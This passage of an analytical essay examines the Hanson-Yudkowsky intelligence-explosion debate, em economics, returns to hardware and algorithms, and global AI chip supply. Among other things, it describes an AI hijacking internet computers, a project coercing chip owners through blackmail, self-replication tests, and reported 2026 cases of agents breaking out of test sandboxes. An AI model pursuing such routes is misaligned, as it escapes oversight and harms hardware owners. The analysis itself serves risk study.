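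Hanson then asked what could cause such a jump. In rich countries farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of the economy, so even a large improvement in one of them would hardly change the total. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could matter enough. A factory can build a computer far faster than a family can raise and educate a worker. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that a person with a thousand machines is not much more productive than a person with five hundred, so an economy that can make machines quickly but people slowly soon runs short of people. If factories could make both, he thought, output might double every month, every week or faster.

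In *The Age of Em*, a book about what a society of ems would be like, Hanson (2016) estimated that the economy would double every few weeks. He based this on the historical trend and on how long factories today take to turn out their own mass in products. The factory comparison at least accounts for building time, which the 1998 model ignored. But a factory that makes its own weight in goods within weeks relies on suppliers, power stations and chip plants, and the economy doubles only when all of them have doubled. Hanson's estimate therefore assumes that ems would find quick ways to build everything, including whatever is slowest to copy.

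Hanson expects most of the growth in an em economy to come from making more labour and capital, with innovation mattering less than it does today. He calls it a myth that the speed of em minds would be the main reason for fast growth. He assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person costs as much as a thousand ems at human speed. The same computers supply the same total hours of thought either way.

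Each new generation of chips made Yudkowsky's imaginary chip researchers faster. Growth in his scenario came from ideas, which accumulate with thinking time, whereas ems in Hanson's model mostly add to the workforce.

### How far ahead could the first project get?

Hanson used ems in the 2008 debate to argue that a single project was unlikely to take over the world. In a 22 November post, he supposed that the exclusive right to make an em cheaper than most human workers would be worth trillions of dollars. No investors would risk a trillion on a project with a 1% chance of success, but once an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures.

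Hanson expected money to pour into rival projects once one project had emulated a brain. He could not imagine many different ways to do this, so the rivals would not have to start again with a new approach. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would next try to make its em cheaper. The first em would probably include far more biological detail than it needed, so engineers would try one shortcut after another, checking each time that the em was still sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude easily, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find. A few key insights would help a great deal, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements. The first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one or to make one very cheaply.

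Carl Shulman thought this overlooked what the leading project could do with its ems. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project can stop hiring. It can run its best engineers at high speed until they have learned whatever they lack, then copy them many times. Copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would also have the same aims, which would make it easier to keep secrets. Hanson answered that twins quarrel and ideological movements split, and that firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty.

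Hanson also accused Shulman of a basic confusion in economics. He argued that using an em for its own research costs the leader the rent it could have earned on that em, and that anyone else with money could rent ems and do the same research. James Miller added that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed. These objections hold if the leader sells or rents out its ems. Shulman's leader does neither, because selling would give away the secret and turn a monopoly into a competitive market. Its rivals then cannot get ems at any price and can hire only human researchers.

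Hanson based the one-year lead on how fast rivals copy each other when humans do the research. A year is a modest advantage in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but in one that doubles every month it is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Whether a leader could get anything like that depends on how quickly its ems improve themselves.

### Shulman's equation

Shulman described this feedback with three quantities. The research stock *s* is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design of ems. The hardware *h* is the amount of computing the project has, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency *e* is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the project has already done. Since *h* units of hardware run *h·e* researchers, the stock grows at the rate

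ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman did not solve the equation or say what *e(s)* looks like. A simple choice is e = s^r, where *r*, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the research stock doubles once. If *s* and *e* are both measured as multiples of their starting values, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is

s = (1 + (1 − r)·h·t)^(1/(1 − r))

When *r* is below 1, the research stock keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. At *r* = 1 the equation becomes d*s*/d*t* = *h*·*s*, and growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the quantity in the brackets shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)·*h*), and the research stock becomes infinite.

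For example, suppose a thousand people have worked on emulation for ten years, building a stock of 10,000 researcher-years, and the project then gets enough hardware to run a million em researchers. They add another 10,000 researcher-years in less than four days, so *h* is 100 per year. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
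|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3 days | 2.5 days | 1.1 days |
| Second | 14.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 29 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 58 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| In the long run | Each takes twice as long as the last | 2.5 days each, indefinitely | Infinite after 3.7 days |

With hardware for only 100,000 researchers, every time in the table becomes ten times as long, but the pattern stays the same. Hardware appears in the solution only multiplied by time, so it sets the speed of the process, while *r* alone determines whether growth slows down, holds steady or blows up.

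Shulman made the stronger claim that steady doubling would need a different function *e(s)* for every amount of hardware. With much less hardware, he wrote, self-improvement would slow to a crawl, and with ten times as much it would explode. This is wrong for e = s^r, because r = 1 gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware. It is right if "steady doubling" means doubling at one particular pace, such as every 18 months, because the function then has to match the amount of hardware.

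He was also close to right in practice. With *r* = 0.5, the slowing case, a thousand em researchers would raise efficiency by 5% in the first year, and a million would raise it 51-fold. Someone watching for a year would call the first slow and the second an explosion, although the same equation with the same *r* describes both. If the ems also earned money to buy more hardware, *h* would grow too, and growth could accelerate even with *r* somewhat below 1.

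Hanson expects easy gains followed by hard ones, which means *r* would start high and then fall. Growth could not become infinite, but there could still be a large burst. With r = 2, the million researchers would reach a thousandfold gain in about three and a half days, and the same computers could then run a thousand times as many ems even if progress stopped there.

Those times are certainly too short. In the equation, a million researchers working for a day accomplish as much as one researcher working for 2,700 years, but in practice many of the million would duplicate each other's work. Testing also uses hardware, because the only way to learn whether a shortcut drives an em mad is to run the em for a while. An em at a thousand times human speed would live through a month-long test in 43 minutes but occupy as much hardware as a thousand ems at human speed. Researchers have estimated *r*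 for ordinary AI software, but nobody can measure it for ems until one exists.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thought ems were a poor model for the intelligence explosion because they are people. They would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence, and they would have human resentments and forms of madness. An economy of ems would be "just more of the same but faster", which was not what he or Good had meant by an intelligence explosion.

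He also doubted that the savings would be easy. He argued that people might build a working copy of a bird without understanding flight, but that it is a much stronger claim to say they could make the copy thousands of times more efficient, still without understanding flight. Hanson replied that he was measuring from a first em with far more detail than it needed. This is a good answer for the early savings, since the Super Nintendo emulators that Byrnes described made the same kind of saving without anyone redesigning the games.

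Yudkowsky added that engineers who could make ems a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could also make them smarter. That does not follow if the engineers only leave out unnecessary detail, since this produces the same mind on less hardware. It becomes more plausible as further savings get harder to find and the engineers have to learn what each part of the brain does.

Shulman asked Hanson when hand-coded AI would arrive. He imagined an em that studies for a hundred years in eight hours, then splits into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as people, all with working brains to experiment on. He found it odd that they would not be able to build a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson had said that he expected the later problems to be very hard, even for such a rich society. In his 2016 book, the whole em era lasts only a year or two (a year at a thousand times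 human speed is a thousand years of research), which puts him closer to Shulman than the 2008 exchange suggests.

Yudkowsky also did not believe that ems who were smarter, faster and far more numerous than ordinary people would let those people own and trade them for more than a week. Hanson said he had not assumed that ems would be slaves, and that great inequality does not usually lead the poor to exterminate the rich. Shulman pointed out that many genocides of the past century had targeted prosperous minorities. If the ems did revolt, the economy might still grow as fast as predicted, but ordinary people would have no claim on the growth.

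### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Scanning has gone furthest with small brains and small pieces of larger ones. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that cube.

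A brain emulation needs more than a wiring diagram. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a viable one must also model some non-neuronal cells and the systems that adjust the activity of the whole brain, such as hormones. Hanson expected in 1994 that problems with these details would drive early emulations mad.

Computing power no longer limits efforts to simulate a fly's brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and other neuroscientists simulated nearly the whole brain on a laptop, using its published wiring and the same simple equation for every neuron. The model predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. It was still far from a complete fly because researchers didn't know enough about the biology.

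Whether computing would hold back emulations of human brains depends on how much detail an em needs. If an em needed a thousand times as much computing as the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, it would take about 100,000 data-centre chips. The largest AI companies already have that many in single clusters, although ems that cost so much would not replace many workers. The computing would be out of reach only if an em had to reproduce the chemistry inside every cell. Across most of the plausible range, scanners and cell models are now further behind than computers, so the smoother path, in which computers are the last technology to be ready, looks unlikely.

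The spread of language models threatens Hanson's assumption that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, leaving plenty of work for them. He had extrapolated this from AI's slow progress. If AI reaches human ability first, there may be little reason to pay for an em. He later argued, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, that mental work is so varied that human brains could stay useful long after computers do most of it, much as people still do many physical jobs after a long period of mechanisation. According to Foresight Institute's *What If Cheap Emulations* (2023), he still thought in a talk that year that the age of ems could begin within the next century, after a transition of less than a decade.

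The 1998 equation applies to any machine that can replace a worker and whose price keeps falling, so an ordinary AI that could do a whole job would give the same 18 months. Hanson's argument about rivals applies less easily to ordinary AI. He expected rivals to stay within about a year of each other because he could think of only a few ways to copy a brain, but there may be many more ways to write an AI.

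## Could a self-improving AI quickly gain outside computing power?

In Shulman's equation, a project with a thousand times as much hardware goes through the same improvements a thousand times as fast. An AI that suddenly gained more machines might therefore go from slow to fast progress without any new ideas. Yudkowsky called such a gain a resource bonanza and described one in his December 2008 post comparing neurons with chips.

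Yudkowsky's example is a fairly capable AI running on a thousand processors. It is still improving itself, but its planned changes would take another fifty years, so it seems to an observer to have stopped. The AI then looks for weaknesses in widely used software and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky doubted that this would require genius. He thought people write code about as naturally as someone without a visual cortex would paint, so an AI might do better with simple reasoning about millions of bytes. He also thought the AI might expand legally by finding a service with nearly unlimited demand, renting a huge number of computers, and using half of them to pay the bills.

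### Fifty years of work in five

How much the extra machines help depends on how well the program uses them. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with chess, where a program like Deep Blue, which searches through sequences of moves, needs exponentially more computing power to keep gaining strength at a steady rate. Human players seem to improve steadily with steady study because they learn the regularities of the game. He guessed that an AI somewhere between the two might need ten thousand times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast.

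If the speed of improvement follows a power law in computing power, the exponent is 1/4, since 10,000^(1/4) = 10. The table applies this exponent and two higher ones to the fifty years of work.

| Computing power | Exponent 1/4 | Exponent 1/2 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| 100 times as much | 16 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times as much | 5 years | 6 months | 2 days |
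| 1 million times as much | 19 months | 18 days | 26 minutes |

By Yudkowsky's own guess, then, the bonanza shortens the work to five years, a large gain but not yet an explosion. His argument for an explosion depends on what would happen afterwards. The AI would improve itself faster, and each improvement to its code would run on ten thousand times as many machines, so it should lead to more further improvements. He thought this could turn a slow process into a runaway one, much as adding uranium to a nuclear pile does.

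An exponent of one quarter makes that harder, though. Suppose that research output rises only with the fourth root of the number of researchers the hardware can run. Shulman's equation, with e = s^r, becomes

ds/dt = (h · s^r)^(1/4) = h^(1/4) · s^(r/4)

Growth is now exponential only when *r* is 4, so each doubling of the research stock must make the software sixteen times as efficient. In the original equation, twice as efficient was enough. Ten thousand times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but *r* still has to exceed 4 for growth to be faster than exponential.

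Yudkowsky's best answer is that better software could change the exponent. A program that learns to exploit the regularities of a problem moves from Deep Blue's end of the range towards Kasparov's and gets much more from the same machines. In that case the AI needs an insight to set off an intelligence explosion, and the stolen or rented machines multiply the insight's effect.

Current AI systems benefit more from extra computing than Deep Blue did. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. The gains are largest where an AI agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and small where feedback is missing or late. AISI also found that an agent uses thousands of tokens, or fragments of text, on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on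 a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

Using a thousand times as many tokens to complete a task sixty times as long implies an exponent of about 0.6. These figures are rounded, and task length differs from the speed of self-improvement, but they suggest that an exponent of one quarter may be too pessimistic for research that an AI can test by running code.

### Five million years or five minutes

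Yudkowsky also compared the bonanza with human evolution. He wrote that hominid brains grew about fivefold in around five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. At those rates, brain size doubled every two million years, while the AI's hardware would double every 24 seconds. He used the comparison to show how little people might learn about an AI's path from human experience.

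The comparison illustrates well how quickly software can be copied, but it is less informative about what the copying would achieve, because Yudkowsky believed that brains grew large in response to better mental software, which made a bigger brain worth feeding. Evolution had a very long time to fit each addition to the rest. An AI that expands in five minutes would need a program that already works well on five thousand times as many processors, which Jed's remarks about Intel suggest is hard to write.

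In the same post, Yudkowsky argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that ten programmers with one year of experience each cannot replace one programmer with ten years. He expected an AI to avoid this limit by using its new hardware as a single larger mind. This would work only if the machines exchanged data fast enough to work as one.

### Governments, customers and billionaires

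Shulman had considered how a project could get hardware without hacking. In a November 2008 post about emulations (ems), he asked where the first project with cheap ems would find enough computers. If a national government backed the project, it could provide a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems at human speed. Since a few thousand engineers of mixed ability would still have been making progress until then, he expected millions of copies of the best ones to improve the software many times over. If a private firm got there first, he expected its government to find out and use national security laws to take the technology.

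He thought it absurd to suppose governments would leave such a firm alone, but considered what it could do if they did. Fast ems could create music, games and books and sell them online through an existing company, without revealing who had made them. The income would pay for the ems' computers, and the rest would fund research to make the next ems cheaper to run. The firm could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server farms. It could prove its abilities to them anonymously, then gain their cooperation through promises, persuasion, threats or blackmail.

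Rivals can use most of these routes too. If more machines would turn a slow AI into a fast one, its owners have good reason to buy those machines first, and investors have good reason to lend them the money. As Yudkowsky put it in a comment, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and concluded that most takeoffs may well be slow, so anyone predicting a fast one has to explain why it would be an exception.

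Yudkowsky recognised a version of this problem on 3 December. He wrote that an AI might already be using a huge amount of hardware, or might use extra hardware so badly that a hundred times as much would not start an intelligence explosion. He thought this less likely but saw nothing that ruled it out.

### Sixteen million chips

AI companies have since bought or rented so much hardware that the first of those possibilities is now the normal case. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much computing five leading developers use, measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, which might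 have used anything from 1 to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million AI chips are operating worldwide, with another 4 million sold but probably not yet running. If an AI could already use all of OpenAI's chips, taking over every other AI chip in the world would multiply its computing power by about nine. If the speed of self-improvement scales with computing power raised to an exponent of one quarter, the AI would then improve itself 1.7 times as fast. Even with an exponent of 1, it would improve itself about nine times as fast, far short of the ten-thousandfold increase in Yudkowsky's example.

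Only an AI that starts on fewer than about 1,600 of these chips could expand ten-thousandfold. Byrnes's small team trains a human-level AI on around ten, so that AI would need less than 1% of the world's AI chips to expand that much. The bonanza is therefore a serious possibility if a missing idea holds AI back and the program needs few chips to run. If the first human-level AI needs a leading company's data centres, that company has already used up most of the possible bonanza.

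An AI inside such a company could still divert chips from other uses. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving its users, so diverting the other half to research would at most roughly double its research computing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed the risk of "rogue deployments" of AI agents inside developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

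Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone holds a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they use.

This concentration makes Shulman's routes easier in one way, but it makes theft harder. He imagined approaching a few dozen rich people, and today a handful of chief executives could supply most of the world's AI chips. A government that took over all five companies' chips would have six to eight times what OpenAI used. But these companies have large security teams and bill customers for every hour, and when nearly all chips are in use, a thief has to take them from someone who will notice. AI systems are getting better at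 finding software weaknesses, which helps attackers, but the chips' owners can use these systems too.

### Home computers and server racks

Most of the poorly defended computers that Yudkowsky had in mind are outside data centres, and criminals have taken over a great many of them. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers within months of his post.

An ordinary office laptop might run at 10^12 FLOP/s. A million of them would have the computing power of about a thousand H100s, which run at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each. A million gaming computers with the RTX 4090 card that Byrnes described would match about 83,000 H100s, or half a percent of the world's supply.

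Total computing power overstates what scattered machines can do, because a large model has to be in fast memory to run at a useful speed. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, but one that took up 5 terabytes would need 63 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold it. That would take eight of the usual eight-chip servers. Chips inside one of these servers exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, about 72,000 times as fast as a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many large models run best on racks that join 72 of Nvidia's newest chips.

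A network of hijacked home computers could therefore run an enormous number of small models separately, but could run one large model only very slowly. An AI that spread this way would gain many small minds, like Yudkowsky's crowd of chimpanzees, rather than one bigger mind. A brain-like algorithm that fits on one gaming card would change this, because every hijacked gaming computer could then run a complete copy.

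### How quickly can anyone rent more?

Renting enough chips to run a few copies of a large model should be affordable, but they have been hard to find. Under a one-year contract, an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so 64 of them would cost about $3,600 a day. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half of the companies it asked had sold out completely, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

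The price had been $1.70 in October 2025, so it rose by almost 40% in about five months. A million H100s at the March price would cost more than $20 billion a year, and anyone trying to rent that many at once would push the price up much further. An AI that earned more from each chip than other customers could outbid them, and SemiAnalysis thought that prices could rise a lot more before they put buyers off. But the largest clusters are mostly under contracts of four or five years, so even the highest bidder has to find someone willing to give up their chips.

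Owners of computing power are sometimes willing to rent it out. Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (2026) that Anthropic would get the use of over 220,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee within a month, even though SpaceX builds competing AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre cost $12.9 billion and has the computing power of 276,000 H100s. The deal shows that a company can gain access to a very large amount of computing power in weeks, rather than the years it takes to build. But it added only about 23% to the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

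Growth over a longer period has been much larger. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, through contracts that investors and suppliers could see. An AI that improves itself over a couple of years could benefit from similar growth without doing anything unusual.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI tests whether AI models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which test whether a model can obtain resources, obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy itself onto new machines and stay there. The first five models tested posed no credible threat. They could start rented cloud computers but struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

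AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results over time on 11 of the 20 groups. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps of getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access.

AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would need many steps in a row to work without anyone noticing. An attempt that needed five steps, each with a 60% chance of working, would succeed about 8% of the time. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself unprompted. Abilities are rising so fast that these results, which cover models released up to October 2025, are a poor guide to the strongest models of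 late 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so the attack was not an attempt to gain computing power.

Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, a negligible amount of hardware for a model that needs dozens of specialised chips. The closest case to a large, sudden gain in computing power came in September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the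 Press Trust of India. The agent had in effect borrowed another AI's computing power, though a chatbot needs very little to answer a question.

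## What does Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics say about returns on hardware and on algorithms?

An AI with more computing power can use it to run more copies of itself, think faster, run a larger mind, or look for a better design. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains from each of these investments, and whether an AI that reinvests those gains in itself would keep improving or stop. He called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

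Yudkowsky guessed that adding more minds brings the smallest returns, making minds larger or faster brings greater returns, and improving their design brings the greatest. If an engineer splits a processor into ten parts that can exchange little data, the parts never outperform the original and do worse on many problems. For the same reason, he thought, researchers with brains four times the size would probably achieve more than four times as many researchers with ordinary brains. Hanson's model of an economy of ems (brain emulations) counts only the extra minds. After reading a draft of the paper, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he thinks it negligible.

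### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The number *k* determines whether a chain reaction grows, but not how fast. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double in intensity, because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, a thousandfold increase each second.

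The difference matters for hardware because chip factories take years to build. An AI that had to build a new factory for each round of improvement might have a *k* well above one and still leave people years to react. Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer quick investments, and therefore to turn to new chip factories last. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour beats one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold over the year.

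Yudkowsky's three scenarios assume different returns. In the fizzle, ability grows only with the logarithm of effort. If an AI spends a million units of thought on improving itself, it gains 6, the logarithm of a million. If it adds those 6 units to the million and tries again, its gain rises by less than three millionths of a unit. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve little more than one, and Moore's law would end because faster chips would not be worth buying. In the combustion, machines get the same returns as the present world economy, whose roughly exponential growth corresponds to a *k* slightly above one. In the explosion, an AI gets much higher returns because it can change its own size, speed and algorithms.

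A commenter on Yudkowsky's post announcing the report objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, whoever earned the highest return would own the Earth by now. Someone replied that humans have done roughly that among animals. Among people, discoveries spread, which Yudkowsky thought was why China was growing faster than Australia. So a *k* above one does not by itself produce a single winner.

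### What the human brain cost

Yudkowsky concluded that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in the algorithms, even though the size of their brains might suggest that four times the hardware is enough to explain it. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he argued that evolution would have reached humans much sooner if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, had been enough. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and their prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. (The threefold figure that Yudkowsky gave in 2008 compares humans with a hypothetical primate of human size.)

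He then used brain size as indirect evidence about those algorithms. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, brains would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional neurons more worthwhile. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

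By the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, hardware and algorithms make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might take off simply from being given vastly more computing power, as Fermi's pile went critical when uranium was added, though he saw almost no way to estimate how likely that was. Because he rated algorithms far above hardware, allowing this possibility is a significant concession to people who think compute determines the pace of AI progress.

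The argument provides little evidence about how much a larger brain helps. Difficult births may limit the size of human heads, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. John von Neumann's brain was not conspicuously large, and the correlation between brain size and measured intelligence is only about 0.3. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Communication between cells uses four-fifths of the human cortex's energy, and connecting cells becomes harder as a brain grows.

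Diet is another possible explanation for the growth of human brains. The blog post *Neurons all the way down* (2018) summarises findings by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species' brains. Among primates, the number of neurons is roughly proportional to body mass. Apes are the main exception, because their food does not supply enough calories for brains as large as the trend predicts.

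If apes are short of calories, human ancestors who found richer food could have supported more neurons without any improvement in their algorithms. This also answers Yudkowsky's point that brains could have grown quickly, because hunger would have limited their growth. He himself wrote that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably some small adjustments. So the evidence from brain size favours algorithms less clearly than he thought and is compatible with a large role for hardware.

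### One-time gains

Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across generations. A species can acquire language only once. If language accounts for most of that advantage, a larger brain or a better algorithm might not give an AI a similar advantage over people.

Yudkowsky accepted that humans had crossed some thresholds of this kind but doubted that none remain. People still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, rewrite their own mental machinery or expand onto new hardware. The printing press also seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing. But he acknowledged that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to complete sharing. It is hard to tell from historical growth figures which view is right, because a long series of one-time gains looks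 much like a steady return.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 Kasparov played an internet chess game against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point. Four young chess stars helped coordinate the team, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that the voters together had several thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov. He inferred that a crowd of brains connected only by speech wastes most of its computing power.

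He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and conceded that this substantially weakened the evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov, so the game is a poor test of what five thousand copies of an expert could do.

Yudkowsky's broader evidence was that science seems to speed up very little as it gains scientists. The number of published papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If this is because discoveries must follow one another, AIs doing research will also gain little from extra hardware unless it makes them think faster. If it is because human institutions are bad at using people, AIs might avoid the problem. Yudkowsky preferred the second explanation, though he said the sociology of science was not his field.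 Much of his optimism about adding hardware to a single AI depends on which explanation is right.

Yudkowsky used the same explanation to estimate how much computing an AI would need to rival humanity. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives about 10^26 operations a second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years in school, and duplicate each other's work. He suspected that the effective computing power people devote to a problem such as improving AI is within reach of a moderately well-funded project.

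By the end of 2025 OpenAI was using enough chips to match the computing power of about 1.7 million brains, on Carlsmith's central estimate, so Yudkowsky was right that a company could buy the hardware. It would still need algorithms that use that computing power about as well as a brain does.

### Better chess on a smaller machine

Yudkowsky's clearest comparison of hardware with algorithms is chess. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain strength at a steady rate, so progress from hardware alone looks like a fizzle. But programmers also improved the programs. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion FLOP/s, while the later Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion FLOP/s. A player rated 500 points higher can expect to score about 95% of the points.

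By these figures, Deep Rybka had a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. The true fraction was much smaller, because the figure for Deep Blue leaves out the special-purpose chips that did most of its searching. Better algorithms therefore more than made up for weaker hardware.

This supports the claim that better algorithms bring large returns, but it supports the insight-limited view less strongly, because many programmers contributed to the improvement. Yudkowsky thought that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began publishing their code, and this made him take Hanson's picture of shared progress more seriously. Hanson later argued, in a passage quoted on the website of Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, that in sixty years of AI research the high-level architecture of systems had mattered only modestly for their performance. Chess fits both Hanson's view and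 Yudkowsky's, since many modest changes can add up to a large gain.

### Did intelligence get harder to evolve?

In 2008 Yudkowsky inferred from the pace of human evolution that natural selection met no diminishing returns in brain design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defends this inference at length as its main evidence that algorithms can keep improving. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If the second step had needed ten times as much evolution as the first, it would have taken 32 million years. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to expect that an AI that improves its own ability to make improvements would improve faster and faster.

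This inference requires the two steps to be about equally large, and nobody has a scale for measuring them. Yudkowsky relied on stone tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which he thought "just sort of" looked linear or slightly faster. He also argued, without relying on particular fossils, that if later improvements were much harder than earlier ones, other species should have had time to catch up. Humans are far ahead of other species in intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the rest in poison.

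*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers whether selection for better brains might have become much stronger in recent times, hiding a rising difficulty in improving them. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of size *N*. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage fell to 0.03%, the chance would be 0.06% and the time would be 87,500 generations, or about two million years. Evolution would nearly have stopped, so the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen very far.

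But the formula concerns offspring, and intelligence is only one cause of them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people choose the cleverest available partners, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large reproductive advantage. Evolution could then continue quickly even as each gain in problem-solving ability shrank.

There is also a selection effect, because intelligence must have evolved on any planet where somebody is asking the question, even if it almost never evolves elsewhere. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012. If evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps, observers should expect to find them spread roughly evenly over their planet's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans are too short to be one of these steps, so any hidden difficulty probably lies much earlier. This argument deals well with the selection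 effect in the last stretch of human evolution, but not in the earlier stages.

Evolution is an uncertain guide to engineering. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find each step easier because they can plan and natural selection cannot. Animals almost never evolve freely rotating wheels, for example, because half a wheel is useless. He also thought engineers who could build a chimpanzee's intelligence would find the remaining step to a human's relatively small.

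AI developers have since reproduced many of the abilities that evolved late without first reproducing the older ones. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs before any robot could move through a cluttered house as well as a mouse. Because AI progress did not follow the order of evolution, the time that natural selection took between two fossils is weak evidence of how long engineers will take between two abilities.

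### Which growth curves does the past rule out?

Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating past growth as Hanson did, partly because a trend can change when its causes do (the Lucas critique). He also objected that people who extrapolate choose different comparisons and get different results. Kurzweil compares the coming of AI to Moore's law, Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter compared it to prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

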